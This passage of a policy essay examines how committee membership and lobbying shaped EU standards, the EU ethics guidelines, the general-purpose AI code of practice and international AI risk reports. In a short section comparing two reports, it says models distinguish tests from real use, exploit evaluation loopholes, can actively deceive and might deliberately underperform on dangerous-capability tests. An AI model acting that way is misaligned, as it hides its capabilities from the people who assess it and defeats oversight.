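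ETUC reported that Working Group 2 was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft risk management standard. If a group had 20 three-hour meetings for 400 requests, it could spend nine minutes on each. A company with four experts can divide the requests between them, while a charity's only expert has to choose a few. Tight deadlines may therefore increase the advantage of large teams, although long delays also wear down people who pay their own expenses.

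The working group had also set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up as a separate project in 2026. This narrowed the committee's work on risk, because a list of risks directly affects which hazards a company examines. ETUC says the group wanted to finish the main standard sooner, and nothing in ETUC's account suggests that company members asked for the change. An omission from a standard is therefore not necessarily a sign of industry influence.

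Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had deliberately caused delays because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. The Commission's November 2025 proposal could have strengthened the motive for delay. It tied the start of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to the availability of standards and other support, so slowing the drafting would also have postponed the rules. The final law moved the rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies have less to gain from delay now that the dates are fixed, because they may have to comply without a standard to follow.

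### Who decided what "risk" means

The definition of risk is the best candidate for a clause that membership has shaped. ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. It follows ISO's general approach, which treats risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

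Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects 300 qualified applicants a year. Ten of them win compensation of €20,000 each, and correcting the fault would cost €500,000 a year. Judged by the company's finances, the fault is not worth correcting, because it costs only €200,000 a year. Under the AI Act, the assessment starts from the harm to all 300 people, whether or not they sue. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society. But an expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition of risk would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights".

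The same expert said American technology companies pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The dispute delayed work on that standard by more than a year. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, whose public enquiry was due to close in January 2026. CEN and CENELEC also circulated ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption, but it does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements.

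Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that multinationals set the framework for Europe's standards by drafting the international ones. Its figures show that they had the opportunity to do so. It found an editor for seven ISO/IEC standards, and six of these had an editor from a company, Microsoft in two cases and IBM in one. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts.

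But ISO had defined risk this way in its general guidance by 2009, eight years before SC 42 existed, and it expects its committees to use that definition. SC 42's membership could therefore explain, at most, why nobody in the committee challenged the definition until, according to the expert, JTC 21 began to work on standards for a law. A committee with more consumer or human rights organisations might have noticed the problem earlier, but it might also have missed it because there was no AI Act to compare the definition with.

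The same Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 and the corresponding European project in JTC 21, yet the European project departed from the international text. Her employer therefore cannot explain the difference. The committees' other members differed, and so did their tasks, because a European standard has to satisfy the AI Act to gain legal force. The Commission attends JTC 21 as an observer without a vote, but it can deny a standard legal force by refusing to cite it. Unlike the observers in the median voter model, it can therefore affect the result, and here that power probably mattered more than most of the votes.

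The expert also claimed that industry lobbying often kept ISO/IEC standards at the level of recommendations, because requirements "cost industry a lot of money". If true, this would affect the wording of risk controls across many standards. But this is one person's account, and the expert identified no clause that changed from "shall" to "should". ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements. Even without lobbying, international committees have a reason to prefer recommendations, because their members' countries have different laws.

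To test these claims, a researcher would need successive drafts, the comments on them and the employer of each commenter. She could then classify the 400 requests on the risk management draft as making it stricter or looser, and compare how often the working group accepted each kind from company employees and from others. A higher acceptance rate for companies would still be ambiguous, because their comments might be better written or easier to put into practice. She could partly address this by asking independent engineers to rate the comments without knowing who wrote them. At present even a member of JTC 21 would struggle to carry out this study, because the committee's platform links each expert to a country but not to an employer.

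## Changes in AI risk texts from draft to draft

JTC 21 keeps its working drafts private, but two other groups that wrote AI texts for the European Union published theirs. A network of governments has also replaced its original name and aims. Comparing successive versions of these texts shows which risks the writers added, weakened or dropped, and roughly when.

To compare drafts, a researcher first marks every change in how the text treats a risk. Moving a hazard from a compulsory list to an optional one counts as weakening the text's treatment of it, even if the hazard's description stays the same. The researcher then lists everyone who could read and influence the text between one version and the next. If only the committee's members had seen a draft before it was changed, public comments cannot have caused the change.

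A change between drafts often has several possible explanations. Suppose a company asks in January for a hazard to be removed, and the March draft omits it. The company may have persuaded the drafters, but a lawyer may have raised the same objection, or the drafters may have changed their minds. The company may also have made 40 other requests that failed, which a researcher who starts from the changes would miss. Drafters who expect resistance sometimes begin with a stricter text than they hope to keep. If nobody ever wrote a hazard into a draft, comparing drafts won't reveal the omission.

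### Red lines in the EU's ethics guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group to write voluntary ethics guidelines for AI. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, according to slides that Metzinger (2019), a philosopher and member of the group, prepared for an event at the European Parliament. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta also count lobby associations as industry, which brings industry's share to 26 members, or half the group.

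Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at the online retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing the strictest part of the text, the "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. According to Klöver and Fanta, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI.

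A leaked early draft of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's ethics guidelines had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, covers the same four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". A note at the top of that section states that members "did not reach agreement" on how far these areas raise concerns.

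The public consultation cannot explain this change, because it began after the red lines had gone. The change much more likely came from the group's members and the Commission staff who supported them. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for Der Tagesspiegel, Metzinger (2019) recalls that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, asked him whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, and other members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing "red lines" too. By Metzinger's count, three of the lines disappeared completely.

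Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the result as the work of a very diverse group. Metzinger and Pachl both lost the argument and had reason to be annoyed, but they agree on who wanted the change, and nobody seems to have denied it publicly.

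Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, defends its procedure in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She argues that because the group adopted its text by consensus, no set of stakeholders could impose its views. Any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, and none did. This defence is weaker than it seems, because a contested sentence usually survives consensus only if its opponents can accept it. A determined minority can therefore remove a red line more easily than another minority can keep one. Members who dislike the result may still sign because they prefer it to nothing. Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. Häggström, who had helped Metzinger draft passages that the group did not adopt, describes this verdict as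 balanced in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

### Long-term risks and the academics who opposed them

The December draft's section on long-term risks named three examples in its main text: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form moral judgements and act on them) and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. It described their probability as perhaps very low and their potential harm as very high in some instances. It also recommended spending resources on reducing uncertainty about such risks.

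The final guidelines of April 2019 still contain a short section on longer-term concerns, although Klöver and Fanta write that the draft's section disappeared completely. The remaining section recommends regular assessments because the impact could be high. The examples of these concerns moved from the main text to a footnote, which adds that many members of the group considered them unrealistic.

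More people could have influenced this change than the earlier one. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group also met representatives of the member states in January 2019. The comments on general intelligence contradicted each other, as Smuha notes, and reflected an existing split within the group. Members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting.

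Company employees do not seem to have led the opposition. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the long-term concerns stayed in. Smuha recalls that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most disputed points, including this one.

Academics can have ties to industry too. EUobserver reported that many experts who advised the EU, including Floridi, had extensive funding from large technology companies. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, Google and Microsoft funded his laboratory at Oxford. This was a conflict of interest, but his long-held opinion explains his position better. He had publicly dismissed the idea of truly intelligent machines in 2016, two years before the group first met, so a funder seems to have had no need to change his mind. Google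 also seems to have had little to gain from persuading him, since it owned a laboratory whose declared aim was to build general intelligence.

The witnesses suggest that industry pressed for the first change and that a dispute among academics was a major cause of the second. Someone who had only the drafts might blame the company members for both.

The final text was weaker in some respects, but the group also added a passage on trade-offs after commenters asked what to do when ethical principles conflict. The passage states that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, nobody should develop or use the system in that form. Metzinger's complaint that nothing non-negotiable remained is therefore too strong. However, this general rule leaves companies to decide which systems it covers, whereas the red lines named them.

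Two months later the same 52 people delivered a second document, on policy and investment, in which they called on governments to consider binding rules on the critical concerns and recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, one of the original red lines. Because the membership had not changed, it cannot by itself explain why the first document was milder. The audience may explain part of the difference, since the group was asking companies to restrain themselves in the guidelines and governments to make law in the recommendations. The members had also worked together for a year by then, which may have contributed.

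### The EU code of practice, version by version

In 2019 the loss of human control over AI was so controversial that an EU text put it in a footnote. Five years later it was on the main list of dangers in another EU text, the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, and DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* describes it as guidance on how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable ones.

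The drafters published three drafts and a final text. In the table, "main list" means they named the danger among the systemic risks that developers had to assess.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
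| Cyber offence | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as loss of human oversight | Main list | Main list |
| Large-scale manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Discrimination and other harm to fundamental rights | Large-scale discrimination on the main list | Large-scale illegal discrimination on the main list | Optional list | Developers must consider these risks, then decide whether any is systemic |

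The first draft also had a separate entry for the use of AI to automate AI research, which the final list does not have. But the disputed change was to the status of fundamental rights, shown in the last row. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* describes the new status as an "only if you find it" category.

That status affected other parts of the code. Civil society organisations that had taken part in the drafting pointed out in a joint letter (CDT, 2025; 5Rights Foundation, *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants*, 2025) that outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had itself identified. Developers could also decline to share information about optional risks with the European companies that build products on their models. The organisations also warned that the code would be a poor model for later standards because it mentioned fundamental rights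 only for information.

Suppose 5,000 employers screen job applications with products built on one model, and the model ranks applicants with foreign names slightly lower. The first two drafts would have required the model's developer to look for large-scale discrimination. Under the third, the developer could have left such discrimination off its list, and an outside assessor would then have had no duty to test for it.

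### Who could speak to the drafters

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair the working groups and write the code, and more than 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The Commission's published criteria for these experts were expertise, the ability to do the work and independence, including freedom from financial interests that could affect their impartiality, so no employee of an AI developer wrote the code. The Commission also sought a balance of countries and of men and women.

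In each round of drafting the AI Code of Practice, the Commission invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the code was addressed mainly to them. It promised to share minutes with the other participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory wrote with the German organisation LobbyControl, argues that large technology companies used their access to weaken the code. The report found that these companies "enjoyed structural advantages", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

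In June 2025 the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest in the drafting, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). They said that consultancies helping the Commission run the process also did business with large technology companies. The complaint was more about the organisers than the 13 experts, so it would not be evidence of bias in the text even if the groups were right about the consultancies' clients.

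Companies tried to change the text. In a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper on the same draft from the German parliament's register of lobbyists, complains of overly prescriptive rules and of working groups "led by members of civil society". Campaigners were describing the same 13 people when they said industry had captured the process.

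The code's voluntary status gave developers a further advantage, which they would have had even without the workshops. A code that no large company signed would have been a failure for the Commission, so the drafters had a reason to ask for what developers would accept. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said as much when the Commission released the final text, describing the code as "Co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). But developers also had a reason to sign, because a company that stays out must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. This takes considerable effort, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US firms are weakening the EU AI code of practice*.

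### Four explanations for the third draft

Lobbying is one possible reason that discrimination was moved to the optional list. The timing fits, because companies criticised the second draft and the third was looser. But their complaints covered much more than discrimination, and the other four dangers were not moved. Testing a model for help with weapons or signs of evading control is expensive, so companies that wanted only to cut costs would have had good reason to attack those entries too.

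The largest developers, though, were already testing for several of these dangers under their own safety policies, so keeping them on the list was less of a burden for those companies than a new duty to study discrimination would have been. Whoever writes the first draft in a standards committee has a similar advantage. But the list did not match the companies' policies completely. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracked in its own framework, yet the code's final text three months later still listed harmful manipulation.

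According to Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters gave a different reason. They said that downstream companies use general-purpose models in many ways that the developer does not directly know about, so those companies should be responsible. This argument is reasonable for a harm that depends mostly on the final product, but less convincing for the hiring example, where all 5,000 products inherit the same fault and only the model's developer can correct it at the source.

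A third explanation is the law. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of their reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The drafters can rely on the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Weak and old models also discriminate, so one can argue that discrimination does not meet this requirement, while serious help with a biological weapon probably does require high capability. The critics can cite the explicit mention of fundamental rights, as well as the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation and give harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk.

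Politicians who had worked on the Act sided with the critics. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent in March, called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. When the Commission published the final code, it also described the Act as requiring developers to assess risks to fundamental rights, according to Asianet Newsable's *EU releases AI code as Alphabet OpenAI review participation*.

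On balance, the law allowed the narrower list but did not require it. The definition had been fixed since 2024, so it cannot alone explain why the drafters put discrimination on the main list twice and then took it off. But they wrote the first draft within about six weeks of the opening meeting and may have studied the definition more closely later. Several of the drafters, including Yoshua Bengio, worked on the extreme dangers of advanced AI, which could explain why those dangers stayed on the list. Their expertise cannot alone explain the removal of discrimination either, because largely the same people wrote all the versions.

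Political pressure is the fourth possible cause of the change. The American vice-president attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, between the second and third drafts. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, which Kroet reported at the end of April, but that letter cannot have caused the change because the third draft had come out on 11 March. Lobbying papers, workshops, written comments and the summit all fell within the same 12 weeks, so we cannot separate their effects using the drafts alone.

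The last revision, in July, went the other way by requiring developers to consider fundamental rights, which the third draft, in March, had left optional. Developers still decide whether such a risk is systemic. The legislators and the civil society groups had both protested between the two versions. If industry is credited with the March change because companies had complained about the previous draft, then by the same reasoning these critics should be credited with the July change.

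The drafters' concessions did not persuade every large company to sign the code of practice. A day after its publication, Meta and Google were still undecided, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Google later signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

Developers had better access than most participants, and the drafters shortened the compulsory list while developers were asking for a lighter code. Developers probably influenced that change, but nobody has shown that the drafters would have kept discrimination on the main list without their influence. The best place to look for evidence would be the minutes of the developers' workshops, read alongside the drafters' notes on each comment.

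### A network of institutes drops "safety"

Governments rewrote the third text themselves. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In their mission statement, the members described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). According to EOC's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the tasks in the statement also include helping governments and societies understand the risks of advanced AI and proposing ways to reduce them.

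After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* said the network's mandate had changed as well as its name.

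| | November 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | The same ten |
| Leading member | United States, as first chair | United Kingdom, as coordinator |
| Stated aims | Advance AI safety, explain risks, propose ways to reduce them | Improve and share methods for measuring and evaluating advanced AI |

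Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke mainly of benefits. Greenberg's *AI Security Institute Focuses on AI Measurements and Evaluations* quotes him as saying that uniting countries on evaluation and research would "unlock AI's benefits for everyone". BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* quotes another remark, in which he called trust in AI critical.

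The network had the same ten members before and after it was renamed, and no company had a seat, so membership cannot explain the new name. But some members had changed what they wanted. The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name in February 2025, and in June the new American administration turned its AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes of Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all kept "safety" in their names. If members had wanted the network's name to match their own, more would have wanted to keep the word than to drop it.

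The two members that had dropped it also had the network's best-known institutes, and most of the leading developers were in the United States. The result would fit a network in which those two members had more influence than two votes in ten. It would also fit one in which the other members did not care much about the name and preferred to keep the United States involved. Without a record of the discussion, or even a known voting rule, we cannot tell which explanation is right.

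The practical change is smaller than the new name suggests, since testing was already part of the network's work in 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that, after the change, members met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice in evaluation. The aim of proposing ways to reduce risks has become less prominent. A network that only measures can still report that a system is dangerous, but it leaves each government to decide how much danger is acceptable and what to do about it.

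The network's choice of hazards to test would be better evidence of a change in its judgement than its new name. In 2025, before the name change, members jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses. If later exercises test equally capable systems for fewer or milder hazards, the new aims will have affected the network's work on risk as well as how it describes that work.

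## The UN, international and EU expert panels on AI

Three expert panels assess AI risks for governments, and each treats AI developers' employees differently. The UN panel admits them as full members, their companies can comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, and the EU panel excludes them. Comparing the panels might show whether including developers' employees leads to milder assessments of risk. The effect would be hard to isolate, because the panels also have different tasks and the first two share members and much of their evidence.

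### The vote to appoint the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN panel without a vote in August 2025, through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). But when the Assembly came to appoint the members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 people by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

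The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports objections from the United States and Ukraine. The United States, which voted against the list of members together with Paraguay, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", objecting mainly to the panel's existence rather than to its members or their views on risk. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia, saying he was involved in managing a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The only Russian on the list is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank who also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone.

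The United Kingdom, which supported the panel, urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China, also a supporter, wanted the members to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a core issue.

Governments have some power over the panel, although they do not approve its reports. The UN General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during its 2027–28 session, before the members' three-year terms end. Members who want the panel to continue therefore have a reason to avoid offending too many governments.

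*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article by Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the negotiations that produced these rules. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. He writes that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominations, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet the resolution does not bar employees of AI companies from membership, though it does bar UN employees.

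### Where the 40 members work

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each member. Grouped by main post, the members are mostly academics.

| Main post | Members |
|---|---|
| University | 26 |
| Company | 7 |
| Public research organisation | 3 |
| Charity or news organisation | 2 |
| No current employer given | 2 |

The seven companies are Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, Sberbank, Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS. Oweke counts four members with primary posts at large American technology firms, which matches the first four companies listed here. Four more members founded or co-founded technology companies, among them Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a public laboratory. This means 11 of the 40 members have a present or past company role in their biographies. None lists a post at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

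The Microsoft member runs a laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and charities, and the Google DeepMind member leads AI research and healthcare innovation. Only the Meta member's biography mentions research on frontier AI, the most capable systems. Including developers' employees may therefore give the panel conflicts of interest without much inside knowledge about dangerous capabilities.

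The limit of two members per nationality is also less restrictive than it seems. Only two members are American, but eight hold posts at American universities, including the members from Senegal, Latvia, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These researchers may well bring perspectives that their US-born colleagues lack, but they work in the same departments, apply to the same funders and read the same journals, so their errors are probably more correlated than one would expect from their nationalities.

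### The EU panel's ban on ties to AI providers

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), experts on the EU panel should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The UN panel members who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Sberbank would therefore be unlikely to qualify. The EU experts must also publicly declare their interests, whereas the resolution on the UN panel does not require anyone to publish what its members disclose.

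The European Commission announced the EU panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve for two years and can be reappointed. No country in the European Economic Area may have more than three experts, and at least 48 of the 60 must be nationals of countries in the Area.

A strict rule on conflicts of interest suits the EU's expert panel because its decisions can cost companies money. A simple majority, or 31 of 60 members, can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a danger across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or classify it as a systemic-risk model, which gives its developer extra legal duties. The developer's employees would have a reason to vote against an alert, while a competitor's employees might have a reason to vote for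 one.

Because the panel excludes developers' employees, it needs another way to learn what developers know. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, can ask for a company's documents if at least a third of the members agree. The AI Office may refuse the request. If it consents, only the rapporteur and the members contributing to that task see the documents, to protect trade secrets.

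The panel could therefore vote on an alert when most of its members have not seen the main evidence. Suppose a rapporteur and four colleagues study a company's test results and advise against an alert. The other 55 experts can question them but cannot check the results. If the five have misread the data, a large majority will not correct the mistake, just as in the jury theorem when voters share the same errors. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat, which appoints the rapporteur jointly with the chair. Commission staff therefore help to decide who sees the evidence, although the Commission has no seat on the panel.

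The panel has existed for only a few months, so its findings cannot yet show whether excluding developers' employees changes its judgements of risk.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report also keeps developers' employees out of the writing, but gives their companies a formal chance to comment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers besides its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and none gives an AI developer as an employer. Most work at universities, research institutes or think tanks, and about ten work at organisations that specialise in the future development or dangers of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research, SaferAI and Forethought. These specialists probably affect what the report covers at least as much as the absence of company staff does.

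An advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the UN gives only technical feedback on the draft. The 29 countries include China and the United Kingdom but not the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers. The United States also voted against appointing the panel that wrote the other report.

American companies still took part, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the 18 organisations that the report lists as industry reviewers. These reviewers read a consolidated draft at the same stage as the government nominees, senior advisers and about 30 civil society organisations. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". They have full discretion over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

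Industry, civil society and the writers overlap in places. One of the reviewers listed under civil society is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. Five others, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed a text that their own staff had helped to write. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, supplied the secretariat.

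The list of reviewers shows that companies had a chance to influence the text, but only their comments and the writers' replies could show how the companies used that chance.

### Five risks in two reports

The Safety Report came out in February 2026 and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. The first is nearly four times as long, so the share of each report given to a risk is more informative than the number of pages.

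| Risk | Space in the Safety Report | Space in the UN report | Wording in the UN report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8 of the 51 pages on risks | No section of its own; parts of those on testing, AI agents and security | The risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency |
| Misuse | 26 pages on crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons | Spread over several sections, with a long box on cyberattacks | Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks; the extent of the biological risk is "poorly understood" |
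| Labour | 5 pages | Part of a short section on the economy | Research "does not allow a clear conclusion" |
| Discrimination | No section | Parts of several sections | Current models "exclude and discriminate against many individuals, communities and cultures" |
| Concentration of power | No section | A two-page section and passages elsewhere | It "could enable authoritarian capture" |

The Safety Report's 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition leaves out discrimination because it is explicitly limited to "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes in his foreword that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to complement the UN panel. He chaired both editions, so a change of chair cannot explain the narrower scope.

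The Indian technology minister's foreword to the Safety Report lists concentration of power among the subjects the report reviews, but the table of contents has no section on it. The report may cover the subject under other headings.

If giving developers seats made a panel more lenient, the UN report should be milder than the one by Bengio and colleagues. It does seem more cautious in its conclusions about biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. The UN panel agrees that AI is lowering the expertise required, but says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the danger. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, which limits what it can say about weapons.

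The UN report, however, is at least as blunt as the Safety Report about deceptive behaviour. The Safety Report says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The UN report states that models are "capable of active deception" and might choose on their own to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities.

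The UN report is also critical of developers. It says that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and that without independent assessment "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". It notes that companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and warns of possible regulatory capture. If the seven company employees tried to keep such passages out, they failed, but they may have kept out others, or the other 33 members may have wanted even stronger language.

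The box on open-source AI is a better place to look for company influence, because Meta, Google and Sberbank all release models that anyone can download. It calls open-source AI "a critical pillar of the modern technological landscape" and names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat. It also warns that nobody can withdraw a model after release and that criminals can adapt it. The praise suits three members' employers, but it also suits members from countries that cannot afford to train such models and want to adapt existing ones to local languages. The text does not show whether either group asked for it.

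The difference in timing further weakens the comparison. In April 2026, between the two reports, Anthropic disclosed how well its Mythos model could find software flaws, and the UN report describes this at length. Even a panel with no company employees would probably have used stronger language about cyberattacks in July than in February.

### One chair and shared evidence

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He also helped to write the EU's code of practice. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN report cites the Safety Report at least seven times. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late, and the UN report credits the idea to the Safety Report.

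Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups of experts. Suppose each panel correctly judges whether a risk is serious 80% of the time. If both call it serious, the odds that it is serious rise 16-fold if their errors are independent, but only fourfold if the second panel repeats the first. The real figure would lie between these, since 37 of the UN panel's 40 members had no listed role as chair or senior adviser of the Safety Report, and the UN panel also drew on hundreds of other sources.

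The differences between the reports are not independent either, since the Safety Report dropped subjects partly because the UN panel was expected to cover them. This division of work between two bodies with the same chair explains the gap in their coverage of discrimination at least as well as their membership does. Someone who saw only the finished texts might conclude instead that the UN's more varied members care about discrimination and the Safety Report's specialists do not.

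### The criticism of July 2026

In their Tech Policy Press commentary *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (8 July 2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued that the UN panel had not shown that it was independent. Their complaints concern disclosure, disagreement, evidence and priorities, and some are stronger than others.

The complaint about disclosure is well founded. The UN report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. It lists its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology industry) but gives no amounts or conditions. It does say each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise covers orders from an employer, but it doesn't tell readers which members own shares in an AI company or advise one.

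In their complaint about smoothed-over disagreement, Tucker and colleagues misquote the report as saying that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members objected to something. The actual wording is that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which would be true even if all of them agreed.

The complaint is partly right. The report sets out conflicting evidence on the economy. It contrasts a relative fall of about 15% in the employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect, and it gives growth forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. It gives no such range for loss of control, and no level of confidence or minority view. The report lists seven examples of areas without confident conclusions, including jobs, biological misuse and the environment, but not loss of control. Researchers disagree sharply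 about that risk, so some of the 40 members probably do too.

The critics say that the panel warns against developers' assessments of their own products and then relies on them. One of their examples, the estimate of how quickly AI agents are learning to do longer tasks, is weak because it comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, although METR does depend on developers for access to some models. The report's account of Mythos supports their complaint better, because it relies heavily on Anthropic's own publications for claims such as the discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The browser maker Mozilla supplied some outside evidence, reporting that its security fixes rose from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

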